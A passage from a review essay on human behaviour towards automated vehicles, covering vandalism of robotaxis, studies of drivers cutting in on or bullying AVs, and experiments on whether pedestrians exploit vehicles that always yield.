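Robotaxis are also convenient targets. They are easy to recognise, often stationary and sometimes empty, and no owner is likely to intervene. The Next Web (2018) argued that angry people often don't know which machines to direct their anger at, so they attack the closest one. Crowds burned ordinary cars long before robotaxis existed. The burned Waymo cars in Los Angeles had slogans against the immigration agency on them, which suggests that at least some of the people there were protesting against something other than AVs.

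Safe Street Rebel's organisers saw the 2025 attacks as evidence of opposition to Waymo. Waymo denied this, and each side's position suits its own interests.

### The case against the protesters, and their reply

The most immediate objection is that passengers can get hurt. Waymo called coning vandalism and said it encouraged unsafe behaviour. Safe Street Rebel's mistake with the dark windows shows that even careful activists can misjudge whether a car is empty. Other attackers, such as the vandals in Barmann's report, have taken much less care.

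Attacks on occupied cars also undermine one attraction of riding without a driver, which is feeling safer from other people. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 21% of women in Los Angeles County rated driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for ride-hailing with a human driver.

Opponents also argue that the protests delay a safer technology. In 2023, Waymo and Cruise both said their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles without killing or critically injuring anyone. If robotaxis have fewer serious crashes per mile, delaying them leaves more people exposed to human drivers. One cyclist who had been hit by cars twice wrote to the regulator in support of AVs for this reason. Cruise's safety claim looked weaker later that year, when it ended its San Francisco service after a serious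 collision with a pedestrian.

The cone campaign can't have delayed the commission's vote by much, since it came only four weeks late. Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* quotes one organiser as saying, "We're not damaging anyone's property." That is a reasonable defence of putting a cone on an empty car, but it doesn't apply to slashed tyres or fires.

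On safety, the group argued that the city needed fewer cars and more public transport, not different cars. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, similarly argues that AVs can add to traffic, partly by driving around empty, and so create conditions for crashes they don't cause themselves. If every car were an AV that crashed half as often per mile, but the total distance driven doubled, there would be as many crashes as before. Whether robotaxis will add that much traffic is uncertain, but a low crash rate per mile doesn't by itself show that they would reduce the total number of crashes.

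### Telling protest from opportunism

Researchers could test this view by comparing attacks on robotaxis with attacks on other unattended property on the same streets, such as parked delivery vans and hire scooters. If vandals damage all of them at similar rates, they are probably choosing whatever is available. If they pass several empty vans to reach a Waymo, they object to Waymo or to driverless cars in general. Where rival companies operate similar fleets in the same area, comparing how often each is attacked could show whether the objection is to the company or the technology.

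The dates of attacks would also help distinguish protest from opportunistic vandalism. Attacks by protesters should cluster around votes, launches and news about police use of footage, while opportunistic vandalism should happen mostly on weekend nights and around large crowds. A change in company policy would be more revealing. If Waymo stopped giving video to the police and attacks fell in the following months, surveillance was probably a real motive. A fall in attacks after the cars stopped blocking buses would mean that their driving had mattered more than what they represented.

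The fact that an attacked car was empty is poor evidence of protest, because a protester who wants to avoid hurting anyone and a vandal who wants no witnesses would both choose an empty car. Researchers could interview people convicted of attacking AVs, as the mall robot's researchers interviewed children. But offenders may claim a political cause because it is more flattering than admitting they were drunk or bored, so the interviews would be most useful if researchers compared them with what the offenders said and posted before the attack.

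## Do drivers treat automated cars worse than human drivers?

Very few people attack a robotaxi, but thousands of drivers share the road with one every day. Some cut in front of it or take its turn at a junction, as they already do to each other. Liu points out that people who drive aggressively to get ahead would also drive that way around automated vehicles (AVs), simply because AVs are on the road. To find out whether drivers treat AVs worse, researchers have to compare them with human-driven cars in similar situations.

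Researchers have studied this question with questionnaires, simulators, a disguised car on a Dutch road, and recordings made by autonomous vehicles (AVs). Most results suggest that drivers leave AVs a little less room than human-driven cars, but the evidence that they do so to take advantage of the AVs is much weaker.

### What drivers say they would do

In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) surveyed 998 drivers, 495 in China and 503 in South Korea. Participants read eleven traffic scenarios and rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to do something aggressive in each. Some read that the other vehicle was an AV, and the rest read that a person was driving it.

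Participants reported a greater intention to bully AVs than to bully human drivers, although Paschalidis and Chen note that the scores were low overall. Men reported more aggressive intentions than women, younger people more than older people, and Chinese participants more than Koreans.

Attitudes to AVs hardly predicted these intentions. The correlation was −0.087 across both countries, so attitude accounted for less than 1% of the variation between people. In China the correlation was −0.165, or just under 3% of the variation, and in South Korea it was not statistically significant. This counts against the view that people bully AVs as a protest, because people who dislike AVs should then be much more willing to do it. It doesn't rule that view out, since, as Liu acknowledges, general attitudes often predict specific acts poorly.

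A questionnaire like this can isolate the effect of imagining a machine driver, because little else differs between the two versions. But the participants only predicted their own behaviour, and many had probably never encountered an AV in traffic.

### Why aggression towards an AV may seem more acceptable

Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, asked 956 people to judge another driver's aggression. They watched a video, filmed from the car behind, in which the car in front suddenly braked and kept braking. The researchers told some participants that the car behind was an AV and others that a human was driving it.

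When asked a question that mentioned the victim, participants judged the braking as more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if the victim was an AV rather than a human driver. When asked only about the front car's behaviour, they gave similar answers for both types of victim, even though they had been told which it was. People apparently excuse aggression towards AVs more readily only when something reminds them that the victim is a machine. Seeing a robotaxi's roof sensors might be enough. However, the wording of the question may also have led participants towards the answer they thought the researchers expected.

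Moral disengagement, the ways in which people excuse their own behavior, could explain the difference. Paschalidis and Chen list eight of these ways. People can make the act look better by claiming that it serves a greater good, giving it a milder name, or comparing it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to somebody else or spread it across a group. They can also play down the harm, blame the victim, or treat the victim as an object.

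A driver who cuts in on a robotaxi can excuse this by thinking that the car will stop anyway, that its programmers should have planned for this, or that it was holding everybody up. Some of these thoughts may be accurate. An AV can't be frightened, so it could be morally reasonable to judge aggression towards an empty one less harshly. That excuse is much weaker if the AV has passengers or if the car behind has to brake hard.

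Anger is another possible motive. Liu reports a study of 622 people in which those asked about annoying driving by an AV reported more anger than those asked about the same driving by a human. Participants who thought of AVs as more capable of planning and acting tended to be less angry. He also cites a 2021 survey by Lee and colleagues covering more than ten irritating traffic situations, in which participants judged the self-driving car's actions to be unintentional but still chose more aggressive responses to it than to a human driver. This is surprising because people are usually more forgiving of unintentional acts.

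### Surveys that found little difference

Li and Liu asked about politeness in nine traffic situations, such as whether drivers would avoid following the car ahead too closely. Participants said they would be about as courteous and patient towards AVs as towards ordinary cars. In a second experiment, the researchers asked about discourtesy and impatience, and answers were again similar for both types of car.

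Liu suggests that people may treat AVs differently only when the situation already involves bad driving. Participants may also have paid little attention to the type of vehicle. A 2019 study by Wong likewise found that people reacted to AVs and ordinary cars almost the same way, except that they were more likely to keep going against an AV because they thought they had the right of way. If they were correct, this would hardly count as bullying.

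In Ma and Zhang's video-based study, only participants with aggressive or moderate driving styles intended to behave more aggressively towards AVs. An average across all drivers can therefore hide the fact that some would change their behaviour and others wouldn't. The finding fits the evidence that people who abuse robots online are often abusive to other people too.

### Going first at a junction in Changsha

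For *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026) collected 407 usable questionnaires from drivers in Changsha, China, in November 2023. Participants imagined approaching a junction without traffic lights at 40 kilometres per hour while an AV approached from the right. Chinese rules required them to give way, so the researchers counted going first as bullying.

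Drivers aged 18 to 30, who made up 79% of the sample, rated their intention to go first at an average of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. Only 28.8% agreed that the AV would take avoiding action if they pushed ahead.

The researchers then estimated how strongly several factors predicted the intention to go first:

| Factor | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Social norms | 0.660 |
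| Confidence in handling the situation | 0.162 |
| Worry about a collision | −0.120 |
| Receiving a message in which the AV asked to go first | −0.253 |

A coefficient of 0.660 means that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on social norms is predicted to score 0.66 standard deviations higher on intention, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that social norms drive this kind of bullying more than emotion does.

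That conclusion is too strong. One of the two questions about norms was whether drivers would go first even if their passengers objected. Answering yes states an intention to go first, so the questionnaire partly used one intention to predict another. It also measured fear of a collision but not anger. Because every scenario involved an AV, the survey can't show whether the same drivers would have given way to a human driver.

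The effect of the message suggests that some drivers go first when they don't know what the AV will do. Wang and colleagues also cite a simulator experiment in which drivers were more inclined to give way to human-driven cars than to AVs.

### Simulators and a disguised car

Simulators record what drivers do rather than what they say they would do, but nobody can get hurt in one. In a 2017 study by TRL, a British transport research organisation, drivers accepted smaller gaps at a crossing when more of the traffic was automated. Paschalidis and Chen report that some participants felt more confident because they assumed an AV would react faster and was programmed to avoid crashes. When the AVs were easier to recognise, drivers also made more false starts, so confidence can't fully explain their behaviour.

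The best-controlled test on a real road took place near Rozenburg in the Netherlands in July 2020. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 18 men drive their own cars near a Toyota Prius. In some runs the Prius looked ordinary. In others it carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to hide his hands. The same professional drove the Prius every time and tried to keep to the same speeds.

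Each run had three parts. First, the participant waited at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 kilometres per hour. He lowered a hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it, which gave his critical gap, the smallest gap he would accept. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometre. Finally, the Prius slowed down and he could overtake it.

Participants indicated significantly smaller critical gaps (the shortest gap they would accept) when the Prius was disguised as an AV. They also pulled back in closer to it after overtaking. Their following distance did not differ significantly, as about half left more room behind the supposed AV and the other half left less.

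This pattern makes sense if drivers expected an AV to brake reliably. That expectation would matter more when pulling out in front of the AV than when following it, because a following driver relies mostly on their own brakes. If drivers had simply been annoyed with the AV, they might also have tailgated it.

Halfway through the AV runs, the researchers told one group that the car drove very safely and predicted other people's behaviour accurately. That group's average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, a drop equal to about 14 metres of road at 40 kilometres per hour. A second group was told that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and its average hardly changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. The groups had only nine and eight members, and the difference between them was not significant before or after they received the information.

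Paschalidis and Chen suggest that driver training may need to teach people what AVs can do. A possible drawback, given the Dutch result, is that drivers who learn how careful an AV is may leave it less room.

Drivers who had more trust in the AV accepted smaller gaps. The correlation between trust and gap size was −0.343 among the more aggressive drivers and −0.372 among the others. The correlations for the ordinary car were almost the same, at −0.326 and −0.316, though the first was not statistically significant. Trusting the other vehicle apparently makes drivers bolder whether or not it is automated.

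Soni and colleagues are suitably cautious in saying that their findings suggest "potential exploitation". Their design separates the effect of the AV label from that of AV driving, because only the label changed, but it can't distinguish drivers who trust the car from those who deliberately take advantage of it. Participants also never pulled out in front of the Prius, and the researchers had shown them how to recognise the AV.

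In a German simulator experiment with 17 drivers, participants under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap at a junction in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car. This is closer to evidence of exploitation because the drivers had something to gain.

### The label and the driving

AVs look and drive differently from human-driven cars, and either difference could affect the driver behind. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) separated these effects in a simulator. Participants followed a lead vehicle in four scenarios that varied whether it looked like an AV and whether it drove like one.

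The researchers fitted a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, to each driver's behaviour. When two cars travel at the same speed *v*, the formula gives the gap a driver wants as

*s*₀ + *vT*

Here *s*₀ is the distance a driver leaves to the car ahead in a stationary queue, and *T* is the safe headway, the time the driver wants to keep behind that car when moving. Both were smaller when people followed AVs. If *T* fell by 0.2 seconds, for example, a driver at 50 kilometres per hour would follow about 3 metres closer.

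Two earlier field tests that Reddy and colleagues review suggest that drivers respond both to whether a car is recognisable as an AV and to how it drives. In a Chinese test, drivers who believed in AVs followed a recognisable one more closely, while sceptics left it more room. Neither group changed its behaviour when the AV was unmarked. In an American test, the lead vehicle copied an AV's speed pattern without looking like an AV, and the speed of the drivers behind it varied about 19% less. Both samples were tiny, with ten drivers in China and nine in the United States.

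Drivers may also copy the traffic around them. In another simulator study in the same review, participants kept a median headway of 2.09 seconds when all the other cars behaved like human-driven ones and 1.35 seconds when all of them were AVs, which kept short headways themselves. The participants couldn't recognise the AVs, so they can't have been taking advantage of cars they knew were automated.

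*Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports significant behavior changes in more than 90% of participants, but they didn't all change in the same direction, so the size of the overall effect was unclear.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Recordings of real traffic avoid the problem of people behaving differently in an experiment. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 104,000 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds and gives the positions of the surrounding vehicles ten times a second.

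The researchers kept 25,906 scenes from highways and main roads in which the Waymo was moving at a reasonable speed. A computer program then looked for cars that changed lanes and ended up ahead of another vehicle. The researchers compared cut-ins in front of the Waymo with cut-ins in front of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of it. They measured the gap as the car cutting in entered the lane, from its back to the front of the vehicle behind.

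| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The median gap was about 2 metres smaller in front of the Waymo. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small (Cohen's *d* = −0.22). If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

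The most dangerous cut-ins, those that left the smallest gaps, were rarer in front of the Waymo. They should have been more common if drivers were exploiting its caution as far as they could. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that these gaps don't last because the car brakes reliably.

The two sets of cut-ins came from the same scenes, but the researchers didn't match them one to one. A human-driven car 75 metres away could be in a slow queue while the Waymo had a clear lane, and the difference in speed suggests this happened often. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour at the time of the cut-in. The gaps were 7.51 metres for the Waymo and 9.25 metres for human drivers, so speed alone doesn't explain the result.

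Differences in speed between the vehicles could still explain some of it. The car cutting in was typically 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 for human-driven targets. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them. But a faster car pulls away as it moves in, so its driver needs less room. The paper also states that the Waymo was at least as fast as the other car in 91.4% of cases, which can't be right if the typical car cutting in was faster.

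Other figures in the paper raise doubts about the measurements. The smallest distance during a lane change should never be larger than the gap on entry, but for the Waymo the median smallest distance is 12.10 metres, which is larger. The median lane change took 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's 0.5-second minimum, while the example in the paper took 2.5 seconds. The program may have counted some movements that weren't full cut-ins.

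The recordings also show only the gaps that drivers accepted, but estimating a critical gap requires the ones they rejected too. Waymo's cars leave more space ahead of them than most people do, which may create openings that human drivers don't. The researchers acknowledge that this effect is hard to separate from a driver's intent. They are confident that the asymmetry is real, but it is better evidence of where drivers put their cars than of a wish to take advantage of Waymo's.

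### Following distance

Wen, Cui and Jian used Waymo's recordings to study the drivers behind its cars. According to Reddy and colleagues, the average headway was 2.23 seconds behind an AV and 2.38 seconds behind a human-driven car, a difference of about 2 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. Drivers behind an AV varied their speed more at low speeds and less at high speeds.

Drivers gain almost nothing by following an AV a little more closely on an open road, so exploitation is a poor explanation for doing so. It is more plausible that they trust the AV because it drives smoothly and predictably, but they may not have changed their behaviour at all.

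*Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from Lyft's AVs to test three other explanations for the shorter headways behind AVs. First, traffic conditions may have differed between the recordings of drivers following AVs and those of drivers following people. Second, AVs vary their speed less, which makes them easier to follow closely. Third, AVs have a different overall driving style. The researchers compared similar situations and ran simulations, and found that all three contributed.

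The first explanation is a form of observation bias, which affects any dataset that AVs collect because the cars record what happens on the routes their companies choose. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) notes that AV data at different speeds often come from different kinds of road. For example, when AVs were following, they kept shorter headways at medium and high speeds, which may partly reflect the highways where companies recorded the fast-moving cars.

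An average can change even when drivers treat each type of vehicle the same as before. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the share of following time spent at gaps below one second fell from 13.9% to 7.7% when more of the trucks were automated. This happened because people spent more time behind trucks, where they always left more room. Their behaviour didn't change significantly behind either cars or trucks.

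### Junctions without traffic lights

Drivers have more to gain at a junction, where going first saves time. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach had a stop sign. The recordings came from Waymo's cars in six American cities and Lyft's in Palo Alto, California.

One of their measures was how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to avoid the first. A vehicle travelling at speed *v*, at distance *d* from the point where the two paths meet, needs a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*) to stop in time. At 10 metres per second and 50 metres away, that is 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle braking. The researchers took the highest value in each encounter, and the averages were:

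| Who went first, then second | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Human, then AV | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| AV, then human | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that human drivers bullied Lyft's cars more than Waymo's, probably because Lyft's drove more conservatively. Lyft's higher braking figures are consistent with that conclusion. But Lyft's cars needed about as much braking as human drivers in the same position, and Waymo's needed less, so these averages don't show that drivers forced AVs to brake harder than they forced each other to.

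The researchers also calculated which vehicle would reach the meeting point first if both kept their current speed. Drivers who went ahead of a Lyft were more often on course to arrive second than drivers who went ahead of a Waymo. They may have sped up to beat the Lyft, or the Lyft may have slowed down and let them go, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

At crossings, Lyft's automated cars reached the point where the two paths met an average of 7.35 seconds after a human driver had left it, compared with 4.68 seconds when both drivers were human. Waymo's average was 5.33 seconds, compared with 4.08 for human drivers in the same dataset. Drivers may well learn to go ahead of a car that waits that long, but the study didn't follow individual drivers, so it can't show whether they do.

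Human drivers who went second crossed sooner behind a Lyft AV (3.85 seconds on average) than behind another human driver. They also needed to brake harder behind both Lyft's and Waymo's AVs. The researchers think these drivers may have been unsure whether the AV was going or yielding. The difference between Lyft and Waymo could also come partly from where the two companies drove.

### Trust, frustration or exploitation

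Drivers may accept a smaller gap around an AV for at least three reasons. They may trust it to react well, be fed up with waiting behind it, or be using its caution to save time. Trust and exploitation can overlap, because drivers must believe the AV is cautious before they rely on its caution. Alhuraish and colleagues describe a version of this in which drivers subconsciously accept smaller gaps because the AV's braking makes them feel safer. These drivers may gain some space without harassing anyone.

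Frustration should be strongest after an AV delays somebody. Liu cites a report that many sideswipe crashes seemed to involve drivers who got stuck behind a slow or stopped AV and misjudged passing it. He also says more than 60% of AV crashes were rear-end collisions. Those could come from angry tailgating, but also from drivers who didn't expect the AV to brake.

Some drivers get ahead of AVs out of nervousness. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), colours distinguished automated cars from human-driven ones. One participant overtook cars whose colour suggested dangerous behaviour, to avoid being affected by their changes of speed. In traffic data, this overtaking would look much like a driver exploiting an AV.

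Passengers feel the effects whatever the driver's motive. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. One said that "other cars dare to cut in front of it" and that the robotaxi then drove very slowly. Another said that in Wuhan it kept braking hard when other cars changed lanes or overtook. A third complained that it kept letting others go and moved only when doing so seemed completely safe. The interviews suggest that some riders think other drivers cut in because the car is cautious, but they don't show how often this happens or whether human taxi drivers get cut off less.

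A better test would put the same sensors on human-driven taxis and send them along the same routes as robotaxis. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest using instrumented human-driven cars for this kind of comparison. If some of the taxis also looked like AVs, researchers could separate the effect of a car's appearance from the effect of how it drives. They would need to record the gaps that other drivers rejected and accepted, and how long each driver had been waiting. If drivers accepted smaller gaps mainly after a long wait, frustration would be the better explanation. If they cut in mainly where it saved them time, and did so more often as they became familiar with the cars, exploitation would be more likely.

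## Do pedestrians take advantage of vehicles that always stop?

Pedestrians may be slower than drivers to rely on an AV's caution, because misjudging the AV could get them run over, whereas a driver mainly risks damage to the car. Yet the argument that people would exploit this caution was mostly about pedestrians.

The evidence so far doesn't show that pedestrians routinely exploit AVs. In experiments, people cross in front of AVs about as readily as in front of human-driven cars, or slightly less so. Observations on real streets suggest that people may hesitate less in front of a shuttle that always yields, but these studies are small and didn't measure whether individuals grew bolder over time.

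### A real vehicle that plays Chicken

In April 2026, Soni and Fox reported the first experiment to run Sequential Chicken on a real vehicle facing real pedestrians. The vehicle carried one passenger and had a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. Adults normally walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so the researchers told the 27 volunteers to take small steps and put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them by a factor of about 3.5.

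Each volunteer made 20 crossings, for a total of 540. Volunteers started 6 to 8 metres from the point where their path met the vehicle's, and the vehicle initially started 4.3 metres from it. Volunteers read in their instructions that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them. Because the number of crossings was fixed, volunteers who hurried could go home sooner.

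Every half-second, the software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to meet. If they were, it used the model's solution to choose between full speed and half speed. It never stopped the vehicle for a pedestrian. The researchers had removed pedestrians from the images that the navigation software used to avoid obstacles, so the safety passenger was responsible for preventing a collision and could cut the power by releasing a switch.

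The experiment tested a proposed remedy for exploitation but didn't include, for comparison, a vehicle that always stops, so it can't show whether the remedy made people less pushy.

Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a conflict. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The pedestrian slowed down immediately in 150 of the conflicts (26%).

The 57% figure is a poor measure of how bold people were. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the meeting point after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. This produced more conflicts to study but also pushed the results towards an even split.

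The distance at which people yielded is more informative. Hardly anyone had yielded when they were 4 metres from the meeting point, but nearly everyone had by the time they reached it, unless the vehicle yielded first. The model predicted this pattern closely but was less accurate in the last metre, where it predicted that pedestrians would yield about half the time on each turn, but almost all of them did.

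### Why a collision seemed to cost only three seconds

Treating a collision as being as bad as losing 3 seconds best explained when people yielded. The vehicle's controller had assumed 100 seconds, based on earlier studies.

The difference matters to anyone using the model to control a car. In the simplified game with a 1-second wait, the vehicle would have to proceed without yielding about 33% of the time rather than 1%.

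People may have been avoiding a near-touch rather than a collision. The model applies its penalty whenever both parties are in the same short stretch of path, even if they don't touch, so the 3-second penalty could reflect a moment of discomfort. Soni and Fox suggest that pedestrians who yielded at the last moment may have frozen in surprise and discomfort. If so, this would support Camara and Fox's proposal to use discomfort as a deterrent.

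Alternatively, people may have known that they wouldn't be hit. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and according to the instructions, the passenger would abort the crossing if a pedestrian was at risk. The only penalty was that the researchers would count the pedestrian as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

The three emergency stops support this second explanation, because the pedestrians who said they were testing the passenger added that they would have been less aggressive without that safety feature. Three stops in 540 crossings is only 0.6%, and people's accounts of their own motives can be wrong. But these pedestrians were most aggressive toward the one part of the set-up that they expected to stop for them, as the exploitation argument predicts.

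The speed limit and the passenger never changed, so the data can't separate discomfort from confidence in the passenger. In the virtual-reality work that Camara and Fox described, a simulated car could run people over, and the collision cost was far higher. This also suggests that the promise of safety mattered, though the two set-ups differed in many other ways.

### Crossing in front of a virtual AV

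Virtual reality lets researchers use normal speeds and cars that don't stop. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) describes a Dutch experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues in which people decided whether to cross in front of an AV or a human-driven vehicle. When the gap was 2 seconds, most people waited for both. When it was 4 seconds, most still waited for the AV, but more than half crossed in front of the human-driven vehicle.

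This looks like weak evidence that people are more careful around AVs. When the vehicles travelled at 20 kilometres per hour instead of 10, with the same 4-second gap, more than three-quarters of participants crossed in front of each type. In the statistical analysis, gap size, speed and crossing type predicted people's choices, but vehicle type did not.

Hulse also describes a Canadian experiment by Farooq and colleagues that seemed to show a preference for interacting with AVs. But participants had been told that they had priority over the AV, whereas crossing in front of the human driver meant jaywalking. Their choices may have reflected the rules more than who was driving.

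A more basic problem is that few of these experiments include a car that always stops. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that the AV slowed down in every trial in only 5 studies (16%). In 22 studies (71%), it could yield or keep going. Participants who have seen a virtual car drive on have good reason to be careful, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what people do once they are sure the car will stop.

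*Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 people in Spain and 15 in Australia. The virtual AV sometimes braked too gently to stop before the crosswalk, and participants had learned in practice trials that this could happen. The Australians took fewer risks, and they were more cautious when it was unclear whether the car would yield.

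The Spanish participants also tended to step out earlier when the virtual pedestrians around them crossed boldly, even if the car wasn't going to stop in time. One person who has learned to rely on AVs could therefore draw others into the road, including some who haven't checked whether the approaching car is an AV.

Trust seems to matter as well. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy. On average, participants let five gaps pass before starting to cross, and the gap they accepted was 5.35 seconds. Those who trusted the trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and perceived risk had the strongest influence on the gap participants accepted. This supports one step of the exploitation argument, that people who feel safer accept smaller gaps. But the study included only automated trucks, so it doesn't show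 whether people would treat human drivers differently.

### How far to trust virtual crossings

People behave somewhat differently in a virtual reality headset than on a street. To measure the difference, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, had 18 people cross a Spanish crosswalk and a detailed virtual copy of it. In both, a car approached at 30 kilometres per hour and braked to a stop in front of the crosswalk.

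When the car gave no signal, participants were more cautious in virtual reality. They waited until the car was closer, and therefore slower, before deciding to cross, and they reported feeling less safe. When a light on the car turned green to show that it had detected them, they crossed at about the same time in both versions.

Virtual experiments may therefore make pedestrians look more timid than they are. This would distort a comparison between AVs and human-driven cars if people in a headset are especially wary of a car with nobody at the wheel, but not if they are equally cautious around both. The Spanish experiment can't rule out that special wariness because it had no human-driven car.

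### Hidden drivers and real shuttles

Field experiments with hidden drivers have also produced conflicting results. According to *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020), Habibovic and colleagues found that pedestrians were less comfortable crossing in front of a supposed AV than in front of an ordinary car. Two other teams, led by Rothenbücher and Palmeiro, found that people crossed much the same way in front of both. All three teams drove their vehicles slowly for safety.

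These results don't strictly conflict, because someone can feel uneasy about a driverless car and still cross in front of it at the usual moment.

Hulse watched how people behaved around real driverless pods in a shared space in Greenwich, London, in 2018. The pods travelled at about 15 kilometres per hour and were labelled "driverless" on the side. Of 66 people who reached an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached, 89% didn't wait for it to pass, and most of the 66 crossed in front. In earlier studies of human-driven vehicles at such places, 60% to 65% of pedestrians didn't wait.

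This isn't clear evidence of exploitation, because the earlier figures came from ordinary roads in other countries, and people have less reason to wait for a slow pod. Most people also accepted a gap of 10 metres or less, which Hulse classed as unsafe. A vehicle travelling at 15 kilometres per hour covers 10 metres in about 2.4 seconds, but it could stop in about 3.4 metres if it had the reaction time and grip assumed earlier for a car.

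Hulse concluded that people weren't taking undue risks, because they became less bold as they crossed and usually made way when a pod met them along the path. In a separate survey of 267 people, respondents thought pedestrians would face about the same risk around AVs as around ordinary traffic. Millard-Ball's argument assumes that people will feel safer around AVs, but these respondents didn't expect to.

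An Italian study offers a more direct comparison because the automated and human-driven vehicles used the same crosswalk. In *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians*, Avignone, Bassani and colleagues analysed 24 hours of video from a street near a hospital. The automated shuttle yielded in all 33 of its encounters with pedestrians, while human drivers failed to yield in 20% of their 135 encounters.

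Pedestrians stopped for more than a second in 12% of encounters with the shuttle and 24% of encounters with human drivers. The researchers think the shuttle's predictable behaviour made people more confident. That is plausible, but the shuttle figure represents only four of 33 encounters, so the difference could easily be chance. The shuttle and human drivers also didn't differ significantly in how close they came to colliding with pedestrians.

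The shuttle may have lost time through its own caution, since it waited until the crosswalk was completely clear. A patient vehicle can also get stuck when nobody is taking advantage of it. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol (2024) studied videos from a small, sensor-covered electric car on a Sydney university campus. Its driver was visible to pedestrians and avoided using the horn. Once, a wheelchair user and two helpers blocked a narrow entrance without noticing the car, which waited two and a half minutes until a passer-by spoke to them. The researchers saw no hostility in 304 interactions, though the visible driver and quiet campus probably made it less likely.

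### Robotaxis don't always stop

The exploitation argument assumes that AVs reliably give way to pedestrians, but commercial robotaxis don't always do so. The Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler tried more than 20 times to use a marked crosswalk in front of Waymo cars in San Francisco. He would step onto the crosswalk, look at the car and wait to see what it did (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks* quotes him as saying that the cars stopped about three times in ten and that he couldn't work out why.

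Fowler could make the cars stop by darting into the street. One journalist's experience at one crosswalk is weak evidence. But if cars drive past pedestrians who wait, even where the law gives them priority, and brake for those who step out suddenly, people could learn to step out suddenly, which companies want to discourage.

Waymo has since made its cars more forceful. A product manager told The Wall Street Journal (*Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025) that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco. One pedestrian correctly guessed that the company had changed the programming when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it.

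This makes it harder to study how pedestrians adapt. If people in San Francisco crossed less boldly in 2026 than in 2023, they might have lost interest in exploiting the cars, or the cars might have become harder to exploit.

### Do people grow bolder with practice?

Pedestrians can take advantage of vehicles that always stop only once they have learned that the vehicles do so. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that more pedestrians will cross mid-block as they realise that nothing happens to them, and that cyclists and delivery drivers will learn similar habits. Testing this forecast requires observing people before and after they gain experience with the vehicles.

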